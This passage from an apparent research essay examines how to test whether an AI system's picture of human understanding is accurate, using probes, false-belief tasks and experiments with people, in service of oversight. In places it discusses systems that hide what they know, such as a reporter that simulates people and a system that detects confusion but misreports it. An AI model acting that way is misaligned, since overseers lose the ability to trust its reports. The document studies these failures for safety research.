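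The developers could use a false-belief design to tell an honest reporter from one that simulates people. They could place a dummy in the fog on a test track, so that they knew it was there but the people watching the footage did not. But this works only for questions that somebody can answer. The problem matters most when a system has information that nobody can check, and in those cases a reporter that was honest on the test track might still switch to simulating people.

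Later work has shown that knowledge missing from a model's outputs can often be recovered from its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes experiments with "quirky" models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. In *Activation Oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about activations extracted information from a model whose outputs hinted at a secret word but never stated it. In both cases, researchers knew the answer beforehand and could check the result against it. The probe experiments also provide cases where what a system represents differs from what it outputs, which most tests lack.

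Another approach avoids human labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and co-authors recovered information about truth by looking for directions along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. But people also usually take a statement and its negation to be opposites, so this property can't distinguish the truth from what a person would conclude. Steele and colleagues cite philosophical work finding that tests based only on coherence are fragile.

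*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If the model learned how answers change as evaluators become better informed, it might extend that pattern to the ideal evaluator. It might instead learn to imitate the best evaluator used in training. Developers could tell these outcomes apart only in cases beyond that evaluator's ability, where they would again need some way to know the right answers.

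### Comparing predictions with people's answers

Even a perfect reading of the system would not show whether its picture of human understanding is accurate. One test is to use the picture to predict people's answers, then ask them. The 61% match between Choi and colleagues' decoder and users' own survey answers is one such result.

Agreement with outside annotators is weaker evidence. Cheng and colleagues had three annotators score 90 messages on the same nine dimensions. The largest models reached an AUROC of about 0.72 against these scores, where chance would give 0.5. But the annotators, like the models, were guessing what someone else wanted, so a model could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about the message's author.

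The same researchers found a more specific error by asking crowdworkers about identical questions in two settings. Some participants judged what the asker was seeking from other people, while others imagined asking an AI system and said what support they would expect. For messages that implicitly sought reassurance, 94% chose emotional support or reassurance in the human setting, compared with 58% in the AI setting. For posts from a forum where people ask if they were in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. The language models still gave high scores for validation-seeking, averaging above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce what people expect of each other without adjusting for what they expect of AI.

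Part of the gap may come from the wording, because judging what somebody else seeks differs from saying what you would expect yourself. A further task partly addresses this by having annotators infer an author's intent from either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again expected more practical help and information from AI. The researchers also note that what people say they expect may not be what they prefer, so studies need to observe their choices as well.

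### Comparing predicted and actual misunderstandings

For oversight, it matters most whether a system can tell where people go wrong. Suppose 200 people read an explanation of the driving system's ambulance rule, then say whether the car may cross a red light for an ambulance when someone is in the road. The correct answer is no, and 160 people give it. A model that predicts everyone will answer correctly is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the misunderstandings. A second model predicts that 50 particular readers will be confused, and 30 of them are, so its precision is 60%. Those 30 are among 40 confused readers, so its recall is 75%. Its accuracy is 85%, only five points higher than the first model's, but it is far more useful for deciding who needs a better explanation.

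The error the system predicts should also match the one the reader makes. Someone who thinks an ambulance always overrides the red light needs a different explanation from someone who missed the person in the road. To tell which error readers had made, one could ask for their reasons or choose questions that people making each mistake would answer differently.

False-belief stories provide only part of this check. They are scored by what a character *should* believe given what she saw, but real people don't always draw that conclusion. Noor might taste the milk, notice the carton or let her attention wander. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) is therefore useful because it compares 41 models with people. As Steele and colleagues summarise the finding, larger models are more sensitive to what a story implies about a character's knowledge, but statistical patterns in language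 don't fully explain the effect in people.

A model can also wrongly attribute its own knowledge to someone else. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests whether models playing a character use information the character shouldn't have, such as speech in a language the character doesn't understand. In four models, the net use of such speech was 51 percentage points, counting only languages the models could translate. A system with the same fault might assume that its overseers had noticed a flaw because the flaw was obvious from the information the system had. But people also overestimate what others know, so a system that predicts one person's beliefs about another has to reproduce that mistake.

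Records from oversight experiments could provide a harder test. Those from Wen and colleagues' experiment show which wrong programs the judges accepted. A developer could check whether a state that supposedly means "the reviewer will miss this" predicts those mistakes better than program length or difficulty does. The developer should also test it on new judges, since it might only fit the habits of the original ones.

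### Do explanations based on the picture help people?

A system with an accurate picture of what someone understands should be able to choose explanations that help that person with new cases. One could test this on the driving system with three groups of passengers. The first group gets explanations based on the system's picture of each passenger, the second gets explanations based on its picture of a different passenger, and the third gets a standard explanation. Afterwards, everyone predicts what the car will do in situations the explanations didn't cover.

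If the groups predict 70%, 62% and 61% of cases correctly, fitting the explanation to the person adds about eight points. If they score 70%, 69% and 61%, the system writes better explanations than the standard one, but its picture of the individual adds almost nothing. Comparing only tailored and standard explanations would not show this difference.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) randomised part of such a comparison. Participants wrote instructions for their own chatbot, and before chatting with it, one group saw a chart of the personality traits that the model's activations predicted. The experiment tested whether the chart helped people anticipate the chatbot's behaviour and changed their trust in it. Everyone in that group saw the same type of chart, so the experiment tested the value of showing internal readings, not the accuracy of a system's picture of the reader. The grandmasters who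 learned from AlphaZero's positions improved on new positions, but that study compared the players before and after and didn't vary how well the examples fitted each player.

Testing whether people can predict the system's behaviour is better than measuring their satisfaction with an explanation, because people can like an explanation that misleads them. The test should include cases where the system is wrong. If an explanation persuades people to expect correct behaviour every time, they will usually predict correctly when the system is usually right, but they will miss the errors that oversight is meant to catch. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* notes that lay users generally prefer information about a model's confidence and context to an understanding of its internals, so the most helpful explanation for a passenger might not mention activations.

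### What inspection adds to behavioural tests

If a system wrongly reports that its passenger has understood something, its behaviour alone doesn't show what went wrong. The system may have a false picture of her, or it may have detected her confusion and reported something else. Better data about people could correct the first fault but not the second. Inspecting the system's internal state can help to tell them apart, provided that the state has passed tests that distinguish what the system believes from what is true.

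Interpretability can also reveal assumptions that a system doesn't state. Choi and colleagues' decoder did this better than direct questions. Interpretability can also suggest which behavioural tests to run next. If a researcher found that a state for "the passenger understands" responded mostly to the length of the explanation, they would know to test long, confusing explanations and short, clear ones.

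Inspecting the network can't show what people actually understand. If every passenger took a course on ambulance rules tomorrow, the network would have the same weights and could have the same activations for the same explanation, but its picture of what passengers understand would now be wrong in many cases. The accuracy of that picture depends on particular people at a particular time as well as on the network, so someone has to keep collecting data from those people.

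### People can be modelled well in incompatible ways

All these comparisons assume there is a fact about what the person believes. But several accounts of a person may predict her equally well. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever p × v is greater than c, where p is the probability she gives to rain, v is how much she minds getting wet and c is the trouble of carrying it. The product p × v is 2 if p = 0.2 and v = 10, and also if p = 0.4 and v = 5. These two accounts predict the same choice for every value of c, although they differ on how likely she thinks rain is. In this case, better data, such as how she bets on rain, could distinguish them.

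Other disagreements concern what kind of thing a mind is. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to understand people's goals, limited resources and beliefs, including false ones. They combine several approaches from cognitive science. Some treat people as updating probabilities, some as making the best use of limited time and memory, and some as writing and revising theories that resemble computer programs. They acknowledge that some cognitive scientists would reject these approaches.

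A passenger who wrongly says that the car stopped for a red light may hold a false belief, may know the real reason but have had too little time to recall it, or may have had no view until somebody asked. All three accounts predict her answer, but the useful response differs. A new explanation would help with a false belief, and more time would help with slow recall. If she made up her answer on the spot, there was no earlier belief for the system's state to match.

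Experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities, for instance by giving her more time or asking again in different words. More than one may remain, because people use models of each other for different purposes. In principle, a complete physical description of her brain might predict her answers better than any of these accounts without mentioning beliefs. A description in terms of beliefs is less exact, but an instructor can use it to decide what to explain.

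The developer therefore has to say which predictions the picture must get right. If she wants to know which cases need a second reviewer, two incompatible accounts of human understanding are equally useful as long as they predict the same mistakes. If she wants the system to correct those mistakes, the accounts must also agree on what would change people's minds, and she can test those predictions only by trying the corrections on people.
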